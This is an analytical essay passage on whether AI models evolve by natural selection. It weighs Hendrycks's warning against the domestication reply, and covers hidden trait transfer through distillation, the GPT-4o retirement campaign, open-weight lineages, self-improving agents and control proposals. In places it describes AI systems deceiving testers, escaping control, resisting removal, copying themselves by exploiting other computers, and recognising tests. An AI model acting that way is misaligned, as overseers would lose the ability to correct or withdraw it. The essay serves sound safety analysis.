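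where *r* measures how closely the two animals are related, *b* is the benefit to the one that receives help and *c* is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) People and AI systems share no ancestry, so *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough. He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that cows have not done well out of the relationship.

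The point about favours depends on how advanced AI is. Commercial models that depend on customers are strongly selected to please them, because models that displease customers sell badly. Hendrycks's premise describes a later stage, when AI systems can obtain what they need without people.

He concludes that, because the three conditions guarantee evolution by natural selection, only its intensity is uncertain. But the conditions also do not determine which traits will spread. Wheat meets them too, and it has not become selfish in a way that harms farmers.

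### Selfish genes and selfish behaviour

"Selfish" has two meanings in this debate. Biologists call a gene selfish if it spreads because of its own effects, as though it wanted more copies of itself. In ordinary speech, a selfish person puts their own interests ahead of other people's.

Selfish genes often produce unselfish behavior. Hendrycks gives the example of a worker bee that dies after stinging an intruder to defend the hive. Its death helps relatives that carry the same genes.

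*The Selfish Machine?*, a paper by Boudry and Friederich in *Philosophical Studies*, applies the distinction to pets. Talk of selfish genes explains most when nobody is choosing which animals breed. Someone could say that the genes of cocker spaniels trick people into breeding more spaniels by producing floppy ears and soft fur. Boudry and Friederich call this technically correct but pointless, because everybody already knows that breeders like cute dogs.

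Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. The definition makes his premise easier to defend, because selection favours whatever spreads, but it gives less support to his warning that AI agents will deceive their owners and seize power. He concedes that selfishness in his sense need not involve seeking power or self-preservation, because both can sometimes reduce fitness. The warning therefore needs evidence that deceiving people or gaining power over them would help a model spread in the market.

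### Darwinian by degrees

Lewontin's conditions give a yes or no answer, but populations can meet them to different degrees. Godfrey-Smith developed this idea in a 2009 book that compares evolving populations along several dimensions. One is how accurately copies resemble their parents. Another is how smoothly fitness changes as features change. Computer viruses in machine code score poorly on this dimension because almost any small change breaks them. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or circumstances. Populations that score well on most dimensions are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal.

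Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that commercial AI is a marginal case. The table lists their main comparisons, plus a last row drawn from the history of browsers.

| | Textbook natural selection | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new versions | Random errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a completely new design |
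| Descent | From one or two parents | From many models, including competitors' |
| What chooses | Surroundings that nobody directs | Developers, buyers and regulators |
| Why some spread | Mostly their own features | Their features, but also their owners' market power |

Internet Explorer shows why the last row matters. It succeeded partly because Microsoft made it hard to remove and required it for certain websites.

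Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements freely, because lines of descent become tangled. This holds for models but less so for traits. Bacteria often pass genes to unrelated neighbours, as the paper notes, which can help a useful gene spread faster. If every developer copies a training method that makes models more persuasive, the method spreads even though no single model has many descendants, so an observer who counted only models would miss it.

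The paper treats the question of who chooses as the most important difference, and the rest of its argument depends on it.

### Dogs, breeders and markets

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. His premises need only the broad meaning, which includes breeding. His conclusion about selfishness relies on what usually happens when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

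Dogs vary, inherit traits from their parents, and differ in how many puppies they have. Many breeds are nevertheless meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack them or stop those dogs from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and commercial AI meets that criterion. OpenAI developed GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

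Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill enemy soldiers while keeping full control over which versions it builds. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this. They claim only that selfishness won't appear by default when people do the selecting.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison in an appendix. He answers that people nominally in control often have little choice, since a firm that rejects the most competitive model may lose to one that accepts it. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection. He is right about the pressure on firms, but the argument is too broad because it would also apply to dog breeding. Breeders must sell what buyers want or go out of business, and that pressure has produced many friendly dogs.

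Breeders can only select for what they notice. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A firm can easily see that an AI sales agent has doubled its sales, but it may not notice that the agent did so by misleading customers. If the customers are the ones harmed, the firm may not check carefully.

The equation that Hendrycks cites in support of his argument can show how much this matters. The American scientist George Price published it in 1970, and it splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

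change in average *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *d*)] / *W*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors each individual leaves, and *W* is the average of *w*. The first part, the covariance, measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. In the second part, *d* is how far successors differ from their parent, and E means the average.

Suppose half of all AI agents follow the lax rule "don't get caught" (*z* = 1) and half follow the strict rule "never break the law" (*z* = 0). Each lax agent leaves three successors, and each strict agent leaves two. The covariance is 0.25 and the average number of successors is 2.5, so the lax share rises by 0.25/2.5, from 50% to 60%. Suppose developers then detect one in six of the lax successors and retrain them to be strict. This retraining contributes −0.25, which cancels the covariance, and the share stays at 50%.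 If developers retrain more than one in three, each lax agent leaves fewer than two lax successors, and the trait dies out even though the market rewards it.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Boudry and Friederich expect developers, customers and regulators to keep the correction rate high or prevent lax agents from gaining an advantage. Hendrycks expects competition to widen the advantage and deception to lower the correction rate. He compares deceptive AI to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

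Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from testers, so the argument is circular. They also say that in a truly Darwinian process, the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing. Ofria's experiment casts doubt on the first reply, because his self-copying programs evolved to evade his test without having any motives to hide. It leaves open whether AI developers would overlook such a build-up for many generations, and Ofria did notice the evasion in his programs.

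The history of other technologies partly supports the optimists. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability law as well as customers. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. For thousands of years, breeders didn't understand the inner workings of their crops either, since they knew nothing about DNA, and some of those crops, such as potatoes, occasionally turned out poisonous.

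The comparison with airlines works best where the person who chooses also bears the risk, as a passenger who picks a careless airline may die in a crash. A company that picks a ruthless AI agent may profit while the agent harms customers or competitors, and buyers' preferences will not correct that without help from the law.

### What one model passes to the next

Commercial models inherit program code, training data and methods from their predecessors. Developers may also start from an existing model's weights and train them further, which is the closest equivalent to passing on genes. In distillation, they train a new "student" model on the outputs of an older "teacher" model. Developers, like breeders, can control inheritance only if they know what is passed on, and distillation can pass on more than they intended.

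Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeated it with small models whose weights anyone can download:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
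3. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They trained a student on those examples without showing it the instruction about animals.
5. They asked the student 50 different questions, 100 times each, and counted how often its answer named the animal.

In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the animal was the wolf. The model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers.

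The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues had trained that student with a standard opening line telling it that it was Qwen, and when they left the line out of the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and the researchers found no effect in another model, Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the training method. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin tables of numbers, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated it can be. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights without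 this limit.

Other experiments suggest that attributing the effect to LoRA, as their title does, is too narrow. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent when they trained all the weights freely, but they could restore it by penalizing changes to the weights. More training data strengthened it too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, using a more reliable method than a written instruction to give the teacher its bias. Both findings matter for commercial AI because developers train models in many ways. Cloud's group also found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's training service, whose methods the company does not disclose.

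A more important limit is how closely the teacher and student models are related. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the original effect required both to start from the same initial weights, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models. Hidden preferences in lists of numbers would therefore pass mainly within one company's line of models, or among models that different people adapted from the same original.

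Ordinary text seems to cross that barrier more easily. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to serve as teachers. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people when this helped it reach its goal, and the other learned to avoid such risks. Both then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. They kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve, and used them to train three smaller models from different developers.

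The students became better at the questions and also moved towards their teacher's attitude to risk. In tests that set a business goal against human safety, one student chose the safe option 58.7% of the time after training by the cautious teacher and 31.0% after training by the reckless one. The figures for another student were 51.5% and 28.1%. A second family of teachers, built on a model from the French company Mistral, had weaker and less consistent effects. The students showed no consistent change in how often they refused harmful requests, so the teachers passed on a particular attitude to risk rather than a general disregard for safety.

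Much of the difference came from about 2% of the words and word fragments in the answers, where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Leaving these words and fragments out of training reduced the difference by 29% in one student and 59% in the other. Further safety training had mixed effects. Fine-tuning the students on safety examples made them less likely to avoid harm. Training them to prefer some answers over others made them more cautious, but students of the reckless teacher remained less cautious than students of an ordinary one.

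Inheritance keeps a trait available for selection to act on, but it doesn't make the trait more common. The two teachers differed by 31.4 percentage points, and the two students above kept 88% and 75% of that difference. If every later generation lost the same fraction, about half of the original difference would remain after five generations in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Tang and Yen tested only one generation, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an accidental leaning would fade after a few rounds of distillation unless something kept favouring it.

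Developers have some ways to check for hidden traits. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the changes in a student model's weights after training on several datasets from the same teacher. The hidden trait appeared every time while the skills varied, so the researchers could isolate the trait without knowing what it was and largely remove it. They tested this on preferences for animals, which are much simpler than an attitude to risk. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for hidden biases in the training text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they did not. Hidden biases are therefore harder for a company to detect in text of unknown origin than in its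 own models' outputs.

### Keeping reproduction under human control

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who criticize Hendrycks's argument, agree with him that AI systems could become dangerous if people stopped selecting them. They write that such systems might "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed freely. Systems that copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time or money could evolve the selfish drives that Hendrycks fears, and would then resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this a grave danger to human societies.

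They doubt that even escaped AI would evolve blindly for long, because an intelligent system could plan its own improvements. That is a reasonable point about natural selection, but it isn't very reassuring. A system that plans its own descendants would be making the choices that people make now, and it may not share their preferences. The researchers acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out other routes to disaster. They also set aside the separate, well-known concern that an AI system might protect itself or gather resources because both are useful for almost any goal.

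Hendrycks's remedies are mostly ways to stop competition from making people's choices for them. He proposes several layers of protection, since each has holes:

- Developers could give AI systems goals that balance several moral outlooks, so that no single one is taken to extremes.
- They could build in an "artificial conscience", a separate component that blocks harmful actions, and inspect a model's inner workings for signs of deception.
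- Cooperative AI systems could band together, with people's help, to restrain dangerous ones.
- Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and make treaties that ease the race between countries.

He acknowledges the weaknesses. For example, a group of AI systems strong enough to restrain the others might also turn on people. He concludes by giving most weight to safety research and to cooperation between companies and countries to remove the pressure to compete. Cooperation fits his diagnosis best, because if competition forces buyers to accept dangerous models, a safer model will keep losing until the rules apply to its competitors too.

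In his conclusion, he also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive. That power can weaken without any change in the law if enough people become fond of a model.

### When users defend a model

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would grow fond of charming or funny AI systems, and that proposals to destroy them would cause outrage. The 2025 campaign that made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o fitted that prediction. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

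In August 2025, user protests led OpenAI to change its decision to retire GPT-4o. But survival is only part of fitness, and a model that stays on sale for a few more months doesn't necessarily leave more descendants. Its traits spread only if they carry over to later models. That could happen if OpenAI concluded from the protests that customers want a warmer chatbot and trained its next model accordingly. Competitors who drew the same conclusion could copy the trait without copying GPT-4o's weights.

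Users had also shaped the model before they defended it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Hendrycks warns that this rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. This training adjusts a single model rather than selecting among models, but it can produce the traits that later make users fight to keep it.

By the strict definition, a trait that makes users defend a model is not a step away from controlled breeding, because people still made every decision. Users asked OpenAI to keep the model, and it agreed. Similarly, a dog is still domesticated when its owners refuse to part with it because it is affectionate.

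But control also depends on whether people can reverse a choice once they see a reason to. A trait that makes a model harder to withdraw weakens that ability, whether or not the model is good for its users. Suppose a company discovers that a popular model encourages delusions in a small number of people. The more attached other users have become to the model, the harder it will be for the company to withdraw it. In that respect, such a trait is a small step towards uncontrolled selection, because the model's effects on people begin to determine how long it stays in use.

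Users' reasons for loyalty also matter. Some may have defended GPT-4o because it suited their work, which is how buyers are supposed to influence a product, and others because it flattered them or seemed like a friend. The campaign alone isn't enough to distinguish these motives. A fairer test would compare people who moved to another model with similar people who stayed, asking both groups some months later which model they preferred and how they were doing.

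OpenAI still controlled GPT-4o when it withdrew the model a second time. Users could protest, cancel their subscriptions or try to recreate the model's manner elsewhere, but they could not keep it running because OpenAI had never released the weights.

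## Openly released AI models that many people copy and change

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o for good because nobody else had its weights. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models and share the results, and the developers cannot recall the copies. An openly released model can have thousands of altered descendants in use at once for selection to act on, whereas a company that replaces each model with the next leaves no such variants.

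### Family trees on Hugging Face

Many of these models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of the 1.86 million models it held at the time. A model's record can name the model it came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. People make new models from old ones in four main ways:

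- Fine-tuning trains the old model further on new data.
- An adapter is a small extra file that changes how the old model behaves without altering its weights.
- Quantization stores the same weights with less precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
- Merging combines two or more models into one.

Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction because the new model has several parents. Merging is much rarer than the other three methods, which resemble asexual reproduction.

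IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized versions and 5 were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

Most lines of descent are short. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 of them the parent was itself fine-tuned, and in 10,965 the grandparent was too. About four in five fine-tuned models were one step from the model that founded their family, and only one in 17 was three or more steps away. By comparison, the most valuable ability in Avida's digital organisms appeared after 111 mutated generations. A single round of fine-tuning can change far more than a single mutation, but lines this short give selection few chances to build on earlier improvements.

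Some models also have far more offspring than others. The same counts include about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model had roughly 1,250 siblings. A small number of parents must account for most of the children. This meets Lewontin's condition that types reproduce at different rates, but it doesn't explain why the rates differ. Developers may choose a parent because it performs well, because a famous company made it, or because everyone else is using it. Only the first reason depends on the model's own features. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, as a favoured type does in a population, but many popular products spread that way too.

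### What offspring inherit

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the labels in each model's record, such as its licence, languages and task. They treated these labels as the model's DNA. Models in the same family shared more labels than models picked at random, which meets Godfrey-Smith's loose standard of inheritance.

Siblings, however, were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child independently changed a random 15% of its parent's labels, it would match its parent on 85% of the labels, but two siblings would match each other on only about 72%. For siblings to be closer, they must tend to change in the same ways.

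| Trait | Change from parent to child | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases | From commercial or restrictive terms to looser or share-alike ones |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases | From processing raw input, through translation and text generation, to classification |
| Languages | Far fewer listed | Towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long | Towards automatically generated text |

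These drifts are consistent. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order that accounted for 84% of all licence changes, and a similar ordering of tasks accounted for 95% of task changes. Some of the licence changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. If 15% of children changed licence in every generation, about half of the lines would still have the original licence after four generations. A licence is one of the few ways a developer can control a model after releasing it, so these changes significantly reduce the developer's control.

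The labels are an imperfect stand-in for genes, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that none of the records they compared is a perfect analogue of DNA. Software often writes the labels, and about 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two models may look closely related because their makers used the same tool, even if the models behave quite differently. A child model may also have a new licence but almost the same weights as its parent.

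Price's equation also separates drift from parent to child from selection, placing it in the second part, which measures how successors differ from their parents. Licences would become looser if every uploader chose a loose one by habit, even if loosely licensed models had no more offspring than others. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that market pressures or developers' habits cause the drifts. Their data are good evidence of descent with changes, but weak evidence that a model's own features determine how far it spreads.

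### The argument that AI is becoming evolvable

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI pioneer Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library, they define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, with controlled breeding, from "ecosystem" scenarios, with uncontrolled selection.

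They argue that the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of their examples, cyanobacteria, which unintentionally made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms when they began to release oxygen by photosynthesis. These cases show that a successful replicator can do great harm without being intelligent. They don't show that AI is about to become such a replicator, since rabies and cyanobacteria already reproduced by themselves.

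AI developers already use evolution as a tool. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve better instructions for language models. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning. Other researchers have evolved prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. People decide what counts as success in all of these cases, so this is controlled breeding.

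Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some newer systems are moving closer to uncontrolled selection. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, described by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, which breeds AI agents that write code:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones.
2. A language model writes a changed version of that agent.
3. The system tests the new version on coding problems.
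4. Versions that work well enough join the archive and can become parents.

The agents are selected for how well they write code, so a better agent may also be better at improving agents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* classifies the machine as a system that rewrites the code around a language model rather than the model's weights.

Boudry objects that people still choose what the machine selects for. The machine scores agents on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, and those scores largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is breeding, and the machine is closer to Avida than to Tierra. But unlike crops, the agents help create their own new versions and can get better at it as they improve, so people may find it harder to keep up with what they are selecting.

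### Selecting for capability

Farmers have selected animals and plants for traits such as milk, fur or size, which don't help a cow or a corn plant escape the farm. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this closes "the very gap that enables human control". According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this selection will increase both the "ability and probability" of AI systems deceiving people and escaping.

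A system that is better at programming and persuasion is better equipped to escape, but whether it is more likely to try depends on its aims. Boudry points out that developers have selected chess computers for skill for decades, and that machines far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

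The chess example shows that skill alone does not give a program the goal of escaping, but it is a poor guide to the danger if that goal arises some other way, because a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that runs code and sends messages could do damage with a fairly mild fault in its goals, and selection for ability would make that fault more harmful.

Breeders also have to notice a fault before they can select against it. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will inevitably judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day. Developers can run far more tests or look for the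 conditions that trigger failures, but the argument is stronger than a warning about careless breeders because it also applies to those who mean well.

Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that deceptive behaviour in current models already undermines breeders' control. Boudry attributes most of it to the human writing the models are trained on, since a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. He adds that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

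In their reply, the three researchers argue that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They seem right about the danger, but Boudry's point still matters for what happens next, because deception will become rarer if companies catch and correct enough of it. He cites Will Rinehart's claim that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a system's behaviour matches what people want. But a model could also score better because it has become better at recognizing tests, so rising scores are only partial evidence of better behaviour.

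### Borrowing ready-made parts

Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by copying a gene from an unrelated species, without needing the right mutation to occur. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks explains that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this idea to AI, suggesting that a large language model could predict what abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides them. They also compare AI to cancer, which can use developmental programs already in the body's genome.

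People can combine parts of open-weight models by adding somebody else's adapter to a model or by merging two models. AI systems could also pass on what they have learned to their successors, as Lamarck thought living things passed on traits they acquired during their lives. Both processes differ from the evolution of computer viruses, because a program that can read code does not depend on random changes.

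Change that an AI chooses for itself may not be Darwinian. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats it as a third kind of evolution, alongside Darwinian and Lamarckian, and compares the speed of the three in a simple model.

Each member of a population takes one of two actions. In every generation the environment rewards the first action with probability *p* and the second otherwise. Members that took the rewarded action leave *m* offspring, and the others leave none. If a fraction *f* of a family takes the first action, the family's average growth rate, measured as a logarithm, is

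log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A family that always takes the likelier action dies out the first time the environment rewards the other one. A family with any other value of *f* gives up some growth in each generation:

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the environment rewards the first action 80% of the time and a family divides itself equally between the two actions. It loses 0.193 per generation by this measure, so it typically grows about 18% less each generation than a family with the best division. Under purely Darwinian evolution, each family's behaviour is fixed, so the better division spreads only as the family that has it outgrows the other. If that family starts at one in a million, it needs about 72 generations on average to match the other family's size. If it starts at one in a billion, it needs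 about 108.

Under Lamarckian evolution, members of a population learn from the environment and pass on what they learn, so the population can adapt without waiting for a rare type to spread. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, members also decide how many variants of themselves to generate, and keep the best. They prove that when learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest over the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. Trying more variants always helps, but on hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

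All three versions of the model still include natural selection, because families with better behaviour leave more members. Change chosen by AI can therefore be part of a Darwinian process under Lewontin's conditions. But selection explains less of the result, because the agent has already rejected the worst variants. Here the agent chooses, whereas people choose in controlled breeding and nobody does in uncontrolled selection.

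The result then depends on how the agent judges its variants. Lo and Zhao show that if the agent aims at the wrong target, trying more variants only brings it to that target sooner. In the example above, an agent that mistakenly aims for an equal split would settle there and keep losing 0.193 per generation, however many variants it tried. Natural selection could eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. But the correct behaviour in this model is the one that makes a family grow fastest, which in the real world could be very different from what people wanted.

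### When removal breeds resistance

Once copies spread by themselves, people may try to remove them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any removal effort that isn't completely effective selects for copies that can evade it. They compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose there are a million copies of a self-spreading program. In each round, defenders remove 99% of them, and then every survivor makes one new copy. One variant among the million is harder to detect and loses only 10% each round. The average numbers are:

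| Round | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 10.5 |

After four rounds the ordinary copies are almost certainly gone, and about ten resistant ones remain. The defenders have removed more than 99.99% of the original population, but at this rate there will be more than a million resistant copies by round 24. There is about a one in nine chance that the resistant variant dies out by bad luck while it is still rare.

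If there were no resistant variant at the start, the population would die out unless one arose in time. Removal gives an advantage to resistance that already exists or appears during the decline, but does not create it. In this example, the ordinary copies make only about 10,200 new copies before they vanish, so there are few chances for a new variant to appear. If the defenders removed 60% in each round, the population would still die out, but only after making about two million new copies, which gives the program roughly 200 times as many chances to change.

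Removal also doesn't have to be perfect. Since the survivors double, any variant that loses more than half its copies each round will shrink in number. White and colleagues found the same threshold for computer viruses. Defenders can make resistance harder by combining unrelated methods. If a second method also removes 99% of copies, a variant that evades only the first will still disappear. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for much the same reason.

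Today's open-weight models do not multiply by themselves, so the example does not describe them. An exact copy of a model's weights is also no harder to find than the original. But if a website takes a model down, people can still rename or alter it and upload it again. The model then survives because its users evaded the ban.

### Whether many breeders are still breeders

In a press release, the HUN-REN Centre calls for centralized human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Developers have already given up that kind of control over every model whose weights they have released. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this undermines Boudry and Friederich's 2025 comparison of AI with domestic animals. Copying and modifying an open-weight model takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They write that this "looks less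 like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for obedience, later users may select for versions that hold people's attention or get past filters.

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central programme, often without thinking about it, and their different preferences produced many kinds of dog. He argues that the variety of people selecting AI likewise makes it less likely that all AI will become a single selfish type. If somebody breeds a model to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, as with cigarettes.

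Boudry is right about the definition. Even the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium (KVAB), to which Steels belongs, describes selection in a way that supports him. Its press release *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026) states that selection depends on how useful AI agents are to their users, which is what a breeder selects for, or on how efficiently they do their tasks, and that Darwinian evolution inevitably follows.

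His argument about variety is weaker. On Hugging Face, thousands of developers with different aims moved their models towards looser licences, English and thinner documentation, though no one planned these trends. Separate breeders can favour the same traits when they face the same incentives or use the same tools, and some of those incentives may favour harmful traits. If many developers found that fewer safeguards attracted more users, their models might lose safeguards in the same way. The data do not show that this has happened, and the documented trends are very different from selfishness.

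Mistakes are also harder to correct when many people copy and change a model. A company that discovers a fault in a closed model can withdraw it. After an open release, every user would have to stop using the faulty version, including anyone who prefers it. People still decide which versions to use, copy and change, but no person or institution can reverse all of those decisions.

### How close the danger is

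The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and they mainly disagree about how soon it could happen. A commentary in PNAS called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated".

He particularly objected to their warning of a "Wuhan moment", in which AI agents would accidentally endanger the world before anyone could stop them. The coronavirus behind the pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accept this difference but say they meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter rules could have limited the risk. This makes the comparison a better argument for early regulation, but it no longer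 suggests that the danger is near.

Their more direct evidence is that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. In their April paper, they also noted that known agents were not capable of full self-replication and that self-improving systems remained in sealed environments. They similarly qualify their claim that AI may bring a new major transition, because people still supply the power, hardware and repairs that AI needs, and company policies still restrict open-ended evolution.

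Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The three researchers go further and argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

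The original principle is easier to defend because it takes cost into account. Requiring a person to approve each new copy of an AI agent is fairly cheap, so it may be worth doing even if the danger is decades away. Ending the open release of AI models would be much more expensive for the researchers and small companies that rely on them, and the case for it depends heavily on how likely the danger is. The three researchers add that Hendrycks, a leading expert on AI safety, shares their intuition that governments should act immediately. His agreement is some evidence for their view, but weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because they had read his argument and cited it.

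### From warnings to measurements

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose interrupting AI evolution at several points. They would require human approval before AI systems deploy or host themselves. They would treat adapters, fine-tuned versions and merged models as genetic material, reviewing each one and recording where it came from. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. They also recommend licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

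Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't apply such rules without a way to tell which systems are capable of evolving. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work at the Indian Council of Medical Research, suggest checking for five properties. They can be applied to the two main cases as follows:

| Property | Ordinary open-weight model | Darwin Gödel Machine |
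|---|---|---|
| Makes copies or new instances by itself | No, people copy it | Yes, inside the experiment |
| Keeps changes that successors inherit | Yes, in weights and adapters | Yes, in the archive of agents |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, people fine-tune and merge | Yes, a language model rewrites code |
| Faces selection | Yes, mostly by developers and users | Yes, by scores on coding tests |
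| Can act on the outside world | Only if someone connects it to tools | Limited by the researchers |

By this list, neither case is yet an example of uncontrolled selection. Open-weight models have most of the properties but depend on people for copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs the whole cycle, but in an environment that its designers control. The properties have to occur together, so a system with four of them may be much less dangerous than one with five.

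Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as an example of why they think such assessments are urgent. This AI agent can revise its own instructions, skills and memory during a single continuous run, and can combine this with updates to the underlying model. By itself, this is change in an individual rather than evolution of a population. It would become a concern for evolution if the agent could also make copies that kept those revisions, so copying and inheritance need separate checks.

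They would require developers of high-impact agents to record the lineage of everything an agent can inherit, including instructions, memories, tools and merged models. They would also ban agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require each variant to carry a signature that its developer can revoke.

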